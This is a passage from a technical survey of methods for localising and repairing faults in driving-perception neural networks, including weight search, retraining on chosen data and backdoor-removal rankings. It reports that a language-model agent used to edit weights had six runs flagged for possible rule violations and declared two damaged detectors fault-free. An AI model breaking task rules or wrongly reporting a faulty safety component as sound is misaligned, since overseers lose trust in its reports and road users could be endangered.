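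The paper explains the ranking with a backdoor, a hidden reaction to a trigger such as a certain pattern of pixels, which an attacker has planted through the training data. SHARPEN runs the same triggered image through the faulty network and a clean one, and scores each neuron by the difference between its two shares:

$$C(j) = \left|\phi_j^{\text{faulty}} - \phi_j^{\text{clean}}\right|.$$

A layer's score is the average of these differences. Researchers testing a backdoor can easily obtain a clean network, but there is usually no clean counterpart for a network that has learned to mistake pedestrians for riders. An engineer who had one would use it instead of repairing the faulty network. The general scheme compares inputs that violate a requirement with inputs that satisfy it, but the backdoor example provides little evidence of how well this comparison would find the source of an ordinary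 perception error.

### Does localisation earn its cost?

A direct way to test localisation is to run the same repair search on randomly chosen weights. Sohn and colleagues did this with three deliberately under-trained classifiers, repairing one misclassified image at a time in 30 runs each. A run succeeded if it corrected the image and broke none of 200 others that the classifier had got right. With full localisation, Arachne succeeded in 63% of runs on German traffic signs, 37% on small everyday pictures and 20% on pictures of clothing. With weights chosen by gradient alone, it succeeded in 27% of runs on the traffic signs and 20% on the everyday pictures. With random weights, it never succeeded.

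The result favours localisation, but the alternatives it was compared with were weak. The gradient-only and random versions could change just one weight per failing image, whereas full localisation could select several, so part of its lead may come from having more weights to adjust. The random version was also unlikely to pick a useful weight. The last layer of the traffic-sign classifier has 4,096 × 43 = 176,128 weights, and changing one of them can correct a confusion between two signs only if it connects to the output for one of those signs, which fewer than 5% of the weights do. A stricter test would draw at random from the weights of the two confused classes, and draw as many as full localisation selects.

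Some further evidence comes from how often Arachne selects the same weights. Over 30 runs on the most frequent traffic-sign confusion, it selected an average of 4.47 weights per run but only 72 different weights in total, compared with about 134 if none had recurred. When the failures were a random mixture of confusions, it selected 150 different weights, compared with about 161 if none had recurred. The selection therefore depends on the type of error, although weights can recur consistently without being the cause.

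NeuRecover and Arachne use the same kind of search once they have chosen the weights, so comparing them also gives some evidence about the effect of localisation. Tokui and colleagues report that NeuRecover often caused less than a quarter as many regressions as Arachne, and sometimes only a tenth. However, they also changed details of the search, so localisation may not explain the whole difference. SHARPEN beat INNER by up to 10.56% on a combined score for backdoor removal, but these two tools also differ in more than their rankings, so the figure compares complete repair methods.

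None of these experiments establishes that the top-ranked weights cause the error. A successful repair shows that changing them can remove it, but changing other weights might have worked as well. In *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) tested whether existing localisation tools could identify known faults in training programs, such as a wrong learning rate or loss function. The best tool found on average only 31% of them. They then looked for other corrections that worked at least as well as the known ones. When they counted these as right answers too, the best result rose to 61%.

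If a short training program can be fixed in several ways, a network with millions of weights can probably be fixed in many more. There may then be no single answer to which weights are at fault. Vares and Johnson also note that causal repair lacks a recognised benchmark for comparing methods. A ranking of suspect weights is still useful if it leads to a patch that fixes unseen failures and causes few regressions. Evidence, mostly from small classifiers, supports the claim that rankings are useful in this way.

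### Faults that arise in deployment

Some errors have a definite cause because training did not produce them. A network can work correctly on its developers' computers and fail in the car because someone changed something in the transfer. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, distinguish three kinds of deployment fault:

- **Preprocessing.** The images reach the network in the wrong form, for example with the red and blue channels exchanged.
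- **Conversion.** The software that transfers the network stores its weights incorrectly. It may flip the kernels, which are the small grids of weights in a convolutional layer.
- **Output convention.** The network and the program that reads its results disagree about their order. A detector may give a box's position as (x, y) while the program expects (y, x).

A network with a fault such as reversed colour channels still runs and returns plausible outputs, so engineers may mistake the fault for a weakness in training. Fine-tuning is a poor remedy for this kind of fault. In one of the study's classifiers with reversed channels, fine-tuning on 500 labelled images recovered 18% of the lost accuracy, and in another it lowered accuracy further. A short script that tried the possible channel orders recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy in both.

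Many of these faults have an exact inverse. Flipping a kernel a second time restores it, so once someone has identified the fault and the layer, the correction follows. The difficulty is in the diagnosis, and the November 2026 study tested whether a language model could make it. Li and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, from the company Anthropic, as an agent that could read a network's weights, run up to 50 batches of images and write changes to the weights. It could not use gradients or consult an original copy of the network. Except in the first round, the instructions did not reveal whether there was a fault at all. The researchers measured

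$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{score after edit} - \text{score with fault}}{\text{score without fault} - \text{score with fault}}$$

on images that the agent had not seen, and counted a network as repaired if it recovered at least 0.8 of the loss.

| Type of network | Faulted networks repaired | Fault-free networks edited |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | 67 of 90 | 0 of 12 |
| Segmentation | 49 of 57 | 0 of 6 |
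| Detector | 7 of 15 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | 123 of 162 | 0 of 21 |

A correct diagnosis led to a repair in 115 of 124 runs, and a wrong one in none of 13. The agent's most useful clue came from normalisation layers, which in many image networks store the mean and variance that each channel had during training. If $v_c$ is the stored variance of channel $c$ and $\hat{v}_c$ the variance measured on new images, the deviation of a layer is

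$$d = \operatorname*{median}_{c}\left|\log\frac{\hat{v}_c}{v_c}\right|.$$

The first layer with an unusually large deviation is the likely location of the fault.

One of the classifiers, a vision transformer, stores no such values. In the first round in which the agent had to decide for itself whether there was a fault, it overlooked four faults, all in this network. Li and colleagues repeated the test with and without reference statistics from a healthy copy. The agent repaired 8 of 12 faulted networks and overlooked none when it had the statistics, but repaired only 4 and overlooked 4 when it didn't. This experiment changes only the information available for localisation, so it is stronger evidence than a comparison of complete tools.

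The detector's stored values did not match its behaviour even when it had no fault. The agent repaired all six faults in the output convention. In three of these, Li and colleagues had added a constant to the score for "background", so that the detector reported fewer objects. Standard training keeps the sum of the constants for all classes close to zero, because their gradients always sum to zero. Two of the three agents noticed that the sum was 6.03, all of it from the background constant, and subtracted this amount, which was close to the true offset of 6.

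The agent repaired only one of nine faults inside the detector. It declared two detectors with flipped kernels fault-free, though they had lost 5 and 9 points of average precision, the standard score for detectors. This is the most worrying result in the study for cars, because a damaged detector that is declared fault-free could end up in use on the road.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a script could replace the agent. After the main rounds, they wrote one that tests for a list of known faults, drawing on the agent's own solutions. On 48 faulted segmentation networks and detectors, the script repaired 30 and the agent 33, and neither edited a healthy network. The researchers then deliberately chose five new types of fault that were not on the list, such as reversing the sign of a layer's weights, and planted them in 15 segmentation networks. The agent repaired all 15 and the script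 4. The researchers say that five more entries would have let the script repair these faults, but the agent could repair them without anyone having to think of them in advance.

The faults were artificial and tidy, with at most two in a network, and each case was run only once. When a network had two faults, the agent tended to stop after finding the larger one. In 12 attempts on the vision transformer and the segmentation network, it never found a flipped kernel behind a scrambled layer. An AI coding assistant ran the experiments and judged the diagnoses, although a second language model agreed with 154 of 156 of its judgements. An audit flagged six runs for possible rule violations. Excluding those runs, the agent repaired 120 of 158 faulted networks.

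The study also excluded the simplest remedy, which is to compare the weights and outputs of the deployed copy with those of the original network. A carmaker normally has the original, and Li and colleagues recommend making this comparison before trying a script or an agent. It would expose most conversion errors directly.

It would not help with a learned error, because the original network has the same error. A learned confusion between pedestrians and riders also has no exact inverse, so the agent's success with flipped kernels is weak evidence that it could repair such a confusion. Li and colleagues cite a benchmark by Ropinski and Kranz in which agents edited image classifiers on request, for example to correct a confusion between classes. The agents nearly always changed only the final layer, and the edited networks' accuracy stayed three to four points below that of the unedited network.

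## How does repair by retraining on chosen data work?

Engineers can often repair a network without knowing which of its weights cause its errors. They collect the images it gets wrong, work out what those images have in common, obtain more images of the same kind, and continue training on a mixture of new and old images. Then they test the network again and repeat the process if it still exceeds its error limits. The training algorithm determines how each weight changes. Engineers control only the data, so retraining methods differ mainly in how they choose or produce the new images.

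### Why the old images stay in the mixture

A single weight $w$ is enough to show how catastrophic forgetting happens when engineers fine-tune a network only on its failures. Suppose that the loss is $w^2$ on the old images and $(w-1)^2$ on the new ones, and that the original training has brought $w$ to 0. Continued training on the new images alone moves $w$ to 1, and the loss on the old images rises from 0 to 1. If the new images instead make up a share $\lambda$ of a mixture, training minimises

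$$(1-\lambda)\,w^2 + \lambda\,(w-1)^2,$$

which is lowest at $w = \lambda$. With 6% new images, the old loss rises only to 0.0036, but the new loss hardly falls either, from 1 to 0.88. With equal shares, both end at 0.25.

A real network often has enough weights to fit both groups of images, so the conflict is usually milder than in this example. The proportion of new images still matters, because too few may leave the failures uncorrected and too many may cause errors on images the network used to handle correctly.

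Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, keep the whole original training set to preserve performance on inputs the network already handles well. In their six experiments, the new images made up between 4% and 16% of the combined set. These shares include duplicates, which give the new images more influence without requiring more labeling.

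### Grouping failures by their heatmaps

The tool in that study, HUDD, comes from work with IEE, a Luxembourg company that supplies sensing systems to carmakers. One of IEE's systems uses a camera on the instrument panel to classify the driver's gaze into one of eight directions, such as top left or bottom centre. The version in the study failed on 5,371 test images. An engineer checking these images one by one can easily miss a cause that affects only a few of them, so HUDD first groups the images whose failures probably share a cause.

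It compares the images by what happened inside the network. For each failing image, HUDD takes the score of the chosen class and distributes it backwards through the layers in proportion to what each neuron contributed. The relevance of neuron $i$ is

$$R_i = \sum_l \frac{z_{il}}{\sum_k z_{kl}}\, R_l, \qquad z_{il} = a_i\, w_{il}^{+},$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's output and $w_{il}^{+}$ is its weight towards neuron $l$ in the next layer, with negative weights left out. If a neuron with a relevance of 1 receives 0.6 from one neuron and 0.2 from another, it passes back 0.75 to the first and 0.25 to the second. The relevances of all the neurons in a layer form a table that Fahmy and colleagues call a heatmap. The distance between two failing images $a$ and $b$ is the ordinary Euclidean distance between their heatmaps:

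$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\left(H_a[i,j] - H_b[i,j]\right)^2}.$$

The clustering starts with each failing image in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds the least variation. HUDD picks the number of groups beyond which splitting hardly makes them tighter. It does this for every layer and keeps the layer with the tightest groups.

For the gaze network, two clusters contained images of eyes whose pupils were barely visible. Two others contained gaze angles close to the border between two classes, and more images of such angles might help the network tell the classes apart. Another cluster contained images of eyes looking straight ahead, a direction for which the network had no class. Retraining could not correct that error, so engineers would have to add the missing class. *HUDD* (2022), a later paper on the tool, notes that engineers may also be able to address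 clusters of borderline cases outside the network, for example by adding a second camera at a different angle.

An engineer interprets a cluster by looking at a few of its images. Looking at five images per cluster means inspecting between 1.5% and 23% of the failures, depending on the network. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) reports a test in which 19 doctoral students chose from a list of possible causes. When they saw five images from a cluster, 89% of their answers were right. With fifteen images, 74% were right, though the group was too small for the difference to be significant. Choosing from a list is also easier than thinking of a cause unaided.

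The clusters can also reveal causes that nobody had listed. For a network that recognises the pose of the driver's head, the images in two of the 17 clusters had white teeth in common. None of the training images showed teeth, which stand out in the greyscale images from an in-car camera.

### Choosing which images to label

Reading the clusters serves the safety analysis, and the retraining does not depend on it. For the retraining, engineers gather a large stock of unlabelled images from cars or a simulator. HUDD computes their heatmaps and assigns each image to the cluster that contains the most similar failure. A perfectly harmless image also has a nearest cluster, so HUDD takes only the closest images and limits their number. The quota for cluster $C_i$ is

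$$U_i = 0.3 \times |T| \times (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times \frac{|C_i|}{|C|},$$

where $|T|$ is the number of test images, $|C_i|$ the number of failures in the cluster and $|C|$ the number of all failures. The factor 0.3 reflects how much labelling the engineers can afford. For the gaze network, with 132,630 test images and an accuracy of 95.95%, the quotas add up to about 1,610 images. The engineers then label these and can ignore the rest of the stock, which in this case held 72,500 images.

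HUDD next duplicates images at random until every cluster is as large as the largest one, so that a rare cause of failure gets as much weight in retraining as a common one. For the gaze network, this turned 1,615 images into 4,192. Training then continues from the existing weights on these images and the original training set.

### Working without access to the network

Computing heatmaps requires access to the network's interior, which a carmaker may not have if a supplier delivers the network as a sealed component. SAFE, the tool in *Black-box Safety Analysis*, works without that access. It passes each failing image through VGG16, a publicly available network trained on ImageNet, and uses the activations near the end of VGG16 to describe the image. A standard statistical method then compresses this description to 256 numbers.

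SAFE groups these descriptions with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions. An image with enough close neighbours is a core point, and nearby core points belong to the same cluster, which can have any shape. SAFE then selects the unlabelled images closest to the core points. This takes far less time and memory than computing heatmaps. For the gaze network's new images, SAFE needed 176 seconds and 74 megabytes, while HUDD needed 3,920 seconds and about 79 gigabytes.

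These savings have drawbacks for safety analysis. SAFE groups failures by features that another network extracts from the images, so two images may end up together even though the faulty network got them wrong for different reasons. DBSCAN also discards isolated points as noise. In the head-pose example, a dense region needed at least nine images, so a cause behind only three or four failures could disappear from the analysis. The paper considers this unlikely to matter because the algorithm derives the threshold from the failures themselves, but in driving a rare failure may be the most dangerous one.

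### What the retraining gained

Both studies used the same six networks. Four are for IEE's driver monitoring and use simulated images, and the other two use real photographs of traffic signs and of faces with or without glasses. For comparison, the researchers also retrained each network on as many randomly chosen new images as HUDD had selected. The percentages are test accuracy, averaged over ten repetitions for the retrained networks.

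| Network | Training / test images | Before | Random images | HUDD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 61,063 / 132,630 | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% | 96.74% |
| Eyes open or closed | 1,704 / 4,232 | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% | 96.29% |
| Head pose | 16,013 / 2,825 | 44.07% | 66.30% | 68.13% | 69.58% |
| Facial landmarks | 16,013 / 2,825 | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% | 79.17% |
| Traffic signs | 29,416 / 12,631 | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% | 93.47% |
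| Glasses | 7,916 / 5,276 | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% | 97.14% |

HUDD raised accuracy by 0.28 to 30.24 percentage points, and SAFE by 0.79 to 34.18. Most of these gains did not depend on careful selection. Retraining on random images achieved at least two thirds of HUDD's gain for every network except the gaze network, and 97% of it for traffic signs and glasses. Selection mattered most for the gaze network, where random images slightly lowered accuracy. SAFE's largest lead over HUDD, almost four points on facial landmarks, is hard to interpret because SAFE selected 659 images there and HUDD only 502.

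The new images may not explain all of the improvement. In a second comparison in the HUDD study, the researchers labelled random images and kept only those that the network got wrong. For head pose, this left an average of about 13 out of 481, which they duplicated to make 697. The retrained network reached 66.73%, almost 23 points more than before, and 13 distinct images are unlikely to account for a gain that large. Retraining also reused the original training data, and neither study includes a control in which training continues without new images, so part of the gain may come from longer training.

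Both studies measure the effect of retraining only by accuracy. After retraining with HUDD, the gaze network was correct on about 370 more of 132,630 images. This is a net gain, and the number of images it got right before retraining but wrong afterward is unknown.

### Describing failures as simulator settings

Engineers have to guess what the images in a cluster have in common, and some causes are hard to see. For example, a head turned to the left may cause an error only when the light also comes from a certain side. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, therefore use a simulator to turn each cluster into a written rule. Their tool, SEDE, is meant for networks that engineers train on simulated images, then fine-tune and test on real ones.

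SEDE starts from HUDD's clusters of real failures and looks for simulator settings that produce similar images. A simulated image counts as a member of a cluster if

$$\frac{d(\text{image},\ \text{centre of cluster})}{\text{radius of cluster}} \leq 1,$$

where $d$ is again the distance between heatmaps. The centre is the most typical failure in the cluster, and the radius is the distance from there to the most remote member.

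For each cluster, SEDE runs three searches with genetic algorithms, which repeatedly combine and alter the best settings found so far. The first search produces varied images that belong to the cluster. The second finds an image near each of these that makes the network fail, and the third finds a very similar image to each failure that the network gets right. Such pairs show the border between failure and success. For instance, if all the failing images showed blue eyes, a successful image with blue eyes would help to rule out eye colour as the cause.

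A rule-learning algorithm then separates the two groups by their settings. For example, one rule might be that the network fails when the head is turned by more than 50.34 degrees. Safety engineers can use such a rule to estimate how often drivers turn their heads that far, which is the exposure figure required for a hazard analysis. They can also feed the rule back to the simulator, which produces new images from the unsafe range and labels them automatically. SEDE fine-tunes the network on these images and part of the original training set.

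Fahmy and colleagues tested SEDE on two head-pose networks and a facial-landmark network. Accuracy fell by up to 80% within the regions that the rules described, and retraining improved accuracy by up to 18 percentage points. The search reproduced 27 of the 31 clusters of real failures, including all 11 for the network with the more adjustable simulator. The researchers dropped one more cluster because they found no failing images for it. Jewellery, which the simulator cannot draw, may have caused those failures. Failures that the simulator cannot reproduce get no rule and no new training images, even if they are common on the road.

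### Making failure images from ordinary ones

Some methods alter images that already have labels, so they need neither a simulator nor a stock of unlabelled images. *DeepRepair* (2020) addresses networks that work well on clean images but fail where they are deployed because of noise and similar disturbances. Engineers can usually collect only a few such failures, too few for fine-tuning. DeepRepair therefore uses style transfer, which keeps the content of one image and gives it the look of another. If a network failed on several murky pictures from a car's camera, style transfer could make thousands of clear training pictures murky in the same way. Each picture would keep its label because it would still show the same objects.

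The method groups the failures, takes a style from each group, and then fine-tunes the network on images restyled to match. The researchers tested it on fifteen kinds of image degradation and compared it with four other ways of altering training data and two repair methods. They report significantly better results on degraded images and slightly better accuracy on clean ones.

Few-shot guided mixing (FSGMix) also starts from a handful of failures. According to You et al., it uses them to estimate what faulty inputs are like in general, rather than copying their look directly, and sets the type and strength of its image alterations accordingly. It makes two altered versions of every training image and fine-tunes the network on the enlarged set. Keeping the originals in the set should limit forgetting, but they make up only a third of it, so the share of new material is much larger than in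 HUDD's mixtures.

Both methods can reproduce failures caused by a scene's appearance, but they are less suited to failures caused by its contents. For example, restyling cannot add e-scooters to a training set that has none.

### Generating missing scenes

*SafeFix* (2025) uses an image generator to supply rare content. It first looks for slices of the data, meaning groups of images with the same attributes, that are rare in the training set and that the network often gets wrong. In a driving dataset, a slice might contain riders at night with large boxes on their backs. A diffusion model, the type of generator behind many text-to-image programs, then produces a fixed number of new images for each slice.

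Generated images may not show what was requested, which is rarely a problem with altered photographs. For example, the generator may leave out the motorcycle and draw a person on foot. Training on such an image with the label "rider" would teach the network the confusion that the repair should remove. SafeFix therefore uses a large vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to check every image and discard those that do not match the request. Engineers then retrain the network on the images that pass.

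According to the paper, this procedure reliably repairs rare-case errors in image classifiers. The paper lists object detection as a possible extension, so the result does not yet cover detectors. Training a detector would require a correct box around every object in each generated image, and the filter would have to check every box. The paper also suggests letting the vision-language model propose new attributes. Until then, SafeFix can presumably find only failures that its existing attributes describe. For example, it would have missed visible teeth if nobody had listed them as an attribute.

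Two further suggested changes would bring SafeFix closer to the Luxembourg tools. Engineers could search the web for real images of a slice instead of generating them, and check the results with the same filter. They could also repeat the diagnosis after every round of retraining until no slice was both rare and error-prone.

### Do yesterday's failures resemble tomorrow's?

All these methods assume that the failures engineers have collected represent those the network would otherwise make on the road. SAFE ignores new images whose cause of error does not appear in the test set, because the test set is assumed to represent real use. Fahmy and colleagues themselves give a reason to doubt this assumption. The simulator that produced their eye images spread head angles evenly over a range, so very few images showed a head turned all the way to one side. A network can score well on such a test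 set even if it fails whenever the driver looks over a shoulder.

HUDD's quota also assumes that the network makes errors on the new images at the same rate as on the test set. The rates evidently differed in the head-pose experiment, where the network got 56% of the test images wrong but only about 13 of 481 new ones, or less than 3%. At that rate, the network would have got about 125 of all 4,700 new images wrong, so most of the 481 that HUDD selected as likely failures must have been images it already got right.

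The faces are probably the reason. The simulator used six artificial faces for the training images, two others for the new images and a single one for the entire test set. The 24-point gain in head-pose accuracy therefore measures improvement on one artificial face, and is weak evidence of how well the network would handle the variety of real drivers.

Researchers' use of the test set adds to the problem. HUDD and SAFE cluster failures from the test set, choose new training images that resemble those failures, and then measure the retrained network on the same test set. The network isn't trained on any test images, but the choice of training images favours the failures that will be counted. You and colleagues raise a related objection to the original evaluations of DeepRepair and FSGMix, which used test data for the repair or in place of a separate validation set. They warn that this can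 make a repair look better than it is. A fairer test would measure the repair on failures from drivers, roads or weather that played no part in choosing the images.

Engineers can also choose images without relying on past failures. HybridRepair, another method in You and colleagues' study, selects new images for people to label from regions where the training data are sparse. *Black-box Safety Analysis* mentions a study that selected images for a driving segmentation network by how much they differed from its training data. Both strategies can reach situations in which the network has not yet failed, but some of the labelling effort may go to unusual images that the network already handles correctly.

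It is unclear whether retraining on simulated or generated images improves a network's performance on real ones. Fahmy and colleagues saw no difference in the trends for simulated and real images in the HUDD experiments. However, they trained and tested each network on the same kind of image, so the comparison does not show that simulated images can repair failures on real ones. SEDE comes closer to showing this because it starts from failures on real images and retrains the network on simulated ones. It links the two using heatmaps, which show that the faulty network processes a real and a simulated image in a similar way. The two images may still differ in details that the network ignores before the repair and learns to rely on afterwards, such as the smoothness of simulated skin.

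The *HUDD* paper argues that retraining on observed errors lets engineers demonstrate that they took measures to improve safety. ISO/PAS 21448, the first edition of the SOTIF standard, emphasizes methods that shrink the unsafe part of the input space. In a safety case, a record of the clusters, the selected images and the retraining would document the effort. Engineers still need new real images to find out whether the unsafe part has shrunk.

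## How are individual weights or layers changed without retraining the whole network?

Fault localisation produces a list of suspect weights, ranging from fewer than ten in some Arachne runs to the weights of a tenth of all neurons in CARE. A repair tool then searches for better values for these weights. Each candidate patch gives a new value for every suspect weight, while all other weights keep their trained values. To test a candidate, the tool writes the new values into the network, runs a set of images through it and computes a score from the results. Most of these tools test thousands of candidates and keep the one with the best score.

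### How many regressions is a fix worth?

The score, usually called fitness, has to reward corrected failures and penalise regressions. A simple version is

$$\text{score} = a \times \text{fixed} - \text{broken}.$$

Suppose candidate 1 fixes 8 failures and breaks 5 images the network used to get right, while candidate 2 fixes 5 and breaks none. With $a = 1$ they score 3 and 5, so the tool picks candidate 2. With $a = 2$ they score 11 and 10, so it picks candidate 1, as it does for any $a$ above $5/3$.

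The right value of $a$ has to come from the requirement, because a search algorithm has no information about what each error leads to on the road. The 8 fixed images might show motorcycle riders for whom the car braked needlessly, and the 5 broken ones pedestrians for whom it would no longer brake. In that case, even $a = 1$ would give the fixes too much weight. If the error rate for pedestrians is already at its limit, the requirement should exclude candidate 1 whatever its score.

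Published fitness functions also include the loss, because counts alone give a search little guidance. A patch that raises the probability of the correct label from 0.2 to 0.4 may leave the label wrong, but it is a step in the right direction and the loss registers it. In the first version of Arachne, Sohn and colleagues used

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{N_{\text{fixed}} + 1}{L(F) + 1} + \frac{N_{\text{kept}} + 1}{L(P) + 1},$$

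where $F$ is the failure set, $P$ is a sample of correctly classified images, and $N_{\text{kept}}$ is the number of images in $P$ that stay correct. Tokui and colleagues found that this formula reacts too strongly to the sizes of the two sets. For NeuRecover they replaced the counts with shares and added a weight $\alpha$:

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{N_{\text{fixed}}/|F| + 1}{L(F) + 1} + \alpha\,\frac{N_{\text{kept}}/|P| + 1}{L(P) + 1}.$$

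Tokui and colleagues ran the same tool with both formulas on nine classifiers. On one clothing classifier, the old formula fixed 30.6% of the errors but caused new errors on 20.1% of the images that had been classified correctly. The new formula fixed 7.5% of the errors and caused new ones on 1.5% of the correctly classified images. They also changed which layers the tool could alter and how it sampled the correctly classified images, but the formula made the largest difference.

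Leaving the losses aside, one fix adds $1/|F|$ to the fitness and one regression subtracts $\alpha/|P|$. Even at $\alpha = 1$, with 100 failures and 1,000 correct images, a fix therefore counts as much as ten regressions. An engineer who wants a fix to count as much as a particular number of regressions has to calculate $\alpha$ from the sizes of the two sets.

The revised version of *Arachne* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, first posted in 2019) gives each image a score of 1 if its label is right and $1/(L+1)$ if it is wrong, where $L$ is the image's loss. The fitness is the sum of the scores over the correct images plus $\alpha$ times the sum over the failures. A larger $\alpha$ favours fixing failures in Arachne but preserving correct behaviour in NeuRecover, so engineers cannot reuse one tool's setting in the other.

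With the revised Arachne's default setting of $\alpha = 10$, a patch aimed at cats mistaken for dogs raised accuracy on unseen images of cats by 40 percentage points but lowered it for dogs by 37. With $\alpha = 1$, accuracy rose by 5.7 points for cats and fell by 3.8 for dogs. The patch made with the default setting had largely moved the boundary between the two classes, and the same could happen between riders and pedestrians.

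### Differential evolution in Arachne

The revised Arachne finds new values by differential evolution, which improves a whole population of candidates by combining them with one another.

1. The tool draws 100 candidates. Each value comes from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of all the weights in the same layer.
2. For each candidate $X$, it picks three others at random and computes a new value for every weight $i$: $v_i = x_{1,i} + F\,(x_{2,i} - x_{3,i})$. The factor $F$ is a random number between 0.5 and 1 that changes with every generation.
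3. It builds a trial candidate that takes each new value with probability 0.7 and otherwise keeps the value from $X$. At least one weight always changes.
4. The trial replaces $X$ if its fitness is at least as high.
5. The tool repeats steps 2 to 4 for up to 100 generations, and stops early if the best candidate stays the same for ten.

If three candidates have the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 for some weight and $F$ is 0.8, the new value is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.52$. The candidates differ widely at first, so the steps are large. As the candidates become more alike, the steps automatically get smaller, which makes the search finer.

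Step 1 need not include the original weights among the candidates, so the procedure does not guarantee that the best patch beats the unrepaired network. For one of the traffic-sign confusions that Sohn and colleagues tried to repair, the patched classifier made slightly more of the targeted errors than the original. Adding the original weights to the first population would be an easy safeguard against choosing a patch with lower fitness.

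Sohn and colleagues tested the revised tool on fully trained classifiers. They used half of the test set for the repair and the other half to see whether the patches carried over to new images. For the most frequent confusion in each classifier, the average results were:

| Classifier | Fixed among the images used for repair | Fixed among unseen images |
|---|---|---|
| Small everyday pictures | 83% | 71% |
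| Clothing | 75% | 59% |
| Traffic signs | 53% | 47% |

The traffic-sign figures rest on 17 errors in each half, so one image changes them by about six points.

Arachne did much worse on mixed failures. When Sohn and colleagues gave it a random tenth of all test errors, it fixed 10.8% of them for the everyday pictures, 8.7% for clothing and 13.0% for traffic signs. A patch of about a dozen weights can correct one type of confusion, but different types require conflicting changes to the same weights. For the everyday pictures, the patches also made the network misclassify 3.1% of the images it had previously classified correctly. The paper's text gives 0.3%, which is inconsistent with its own count of images fixed and broken.

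Arachne's best-known result is a comparison with Apricot, an earlier tool. Apricot trains several more networks of the same design, each on part of the training data, and moves the faulty network's weights towards those of the networks that classify an image correctly. Sohn and colleagues tested both tools on the three most frequent types of misclassification in each of five classifiers. Arachne's patches corrected 61.3% of the targeted errors on unseen images, compared with 10.2% for Apricot. Arachne took 2 to 23 minutes, while Apricot took from 1.5 to nearly 10 hours.

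Apricot was a weak baseline for this task because it is designed to raise overall accuracy. Sohn and colleagues adapted it to target single confusions, but they also cut its training rounds from 20 to 5 and ran it once per confusion, compared with 30 times for Arachne. Apricot left two of the five classifiers unchanged. On clothing and traffic signs, the two tools performed about equally well in most cases. On one classifier of everyday pictures, Apricot raised test accuracy from 76.38% to 78.71% while Arachne lowered it to 74.35%, so Apricot was the better choice there for reducing total errors.

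Repairing one kind of error can increase another. Sohn and colleagues also used Arachne to repair a classifier that judged whether a face was male or female and was wrong much more often about women. Its error rate for women fell from 13.2% to 11.5%, but the rate for men rose from 2.7% to 5.6%. Only about 22% of the pictures show women, so the total number of errors rose. Sohn and colleagues consider this acceptable if rebalancing is urgent. They present Arachne as a source of quick fixes for specific errors that complements proper training rather than replacing it.

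### Particle swarms in NeuRecover and CARE

NeuRecover and CARE use particle swarm optimisation, as did the first version of Arachne. Each candidate is a particle whose position is a list of weight values. It has a velocity, and it keeps a record of the best position it has visited. In every round the tool updates each particle by

$$v \leftarrow \chi\left(v + u_1\,(p - x) + u_2\,(g - x)\right), \qquad x \leftarrow x + v,$$

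where $x$ is the particle's position, $p$ its own best position so far and $g$ the best position that any particle has found. The numbers $u_1$ and $u_2$ are random, between 0 and 4.1 in NeuRecover, and the factor $\chi$, about 0.73, keeps the particles from flying apart.

For example, a weight might start at 0.20 with zero velocity, while its particle's best value is 0.30 and the swarm's best is 0.50. If both random numbers are 1, the weight moves by $0.73 \times (0.10 + 0.30) = 0.29$, to 0.49. Larger random numbers move it past both values, so the swarm can explore beyond the best points it has found. NeuRecover uses 200 particles and up to 100 rounds, so it evaluates at most about 20,000 candidates.

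Arachne picks correctly classified images at random, whereas NeuRecover picks those with the largest error. These images lie closest to the border with another class, so they are the most likely to become misclassified. Tokui and colleagues reason that if these images are still classified correctly, the others probably will be too.

Tokui and colleagues compared NeuRecover with retraining and with their own re-implementation of the first version of Arachne, using three network designs and three image datasets. NeuRecover never caused more than 10% of the correctly classified images to be misclassified, while Arachne did so for almost 40% in the worst case. However, retraining raised accuracy on all nine classifiers, by 0.5 to 2.8 points, while NeuRecover lowered it on seven of them, by up to 2.1 points. The classifiers had been trained for only ten rounds, and Tokui and colleagues note that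 any further training would have improved them, which biases the comparison in favor of retraining.

The researchers expected NeuRecover to work better on a targeted repair, and tested this on cats mistaken for dogs and shirts mistaken for T-shirts. The ranges cover six classifiers.

| Method | Errors fixed for the targeted class | Correct images broken |
|---|---|---|
| NeuRecover | 2.0–12.4% | 0.2–2.0% |
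| Arachne (first version) | 9.5–70.3% | 0.7–23.7% |
| Retraining | 9.2–35.9% | 2.3–12.7% |

NeuRecover broke the fewest images, mostly because it changed little. On the classifier with the lowest break rate, it fixed about 8 of 415 targeted errors and broke about 17 other images. Tokui and colleagues defend this cautious approach because engineers have to investigate every new failure in a safety-critical product, even if accuracy has risen. Practitioners from more than ten companies agreed at an informal workshop that repairs of specific failure types matter to them.

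CARE builds the requirement into its stopping rule. The engineer states a property, for example that an attack may succeed on fewer than 1% of images. The swarm search ends when a candidate satisfies the property, when ten searches in a row find nothing better, or after 100 rounds. CARE then reports failure if the repaired network's accuracy is below the original's by more than a threshold. Separate limits on the property and on lost accuracy are closer to the form of a hazard table than a weight that trades fixes against regressions.

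Sun and colleagues define the distance between the original and repaired networks as the probability that their predictions differ, but they measure it as the difference in accuracy. A repaired network could therefore misclassify hundreds of inputs that the original got right and still meet the accuracy limit, provided it corrected about as many others.

In tests, CARE reduced violations of safety properties to less than 1% of inputs. It also improved fairness by an average of 61.91%, where fairness means that a network gives different groups of people favourable predictions about equally often. The violation rate is a measured result, and only provable repair offers a guarantee.

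### Moving weights together

Weights often interact, so raising one may help only if another is lowered at the same time. A particle swarm cannot record these interactions. SHARPEN, the Shapley-based method from April 2026, uses CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which learns them during the search.

1. The search starts from a change $\delta$ of zero, so from the original network.
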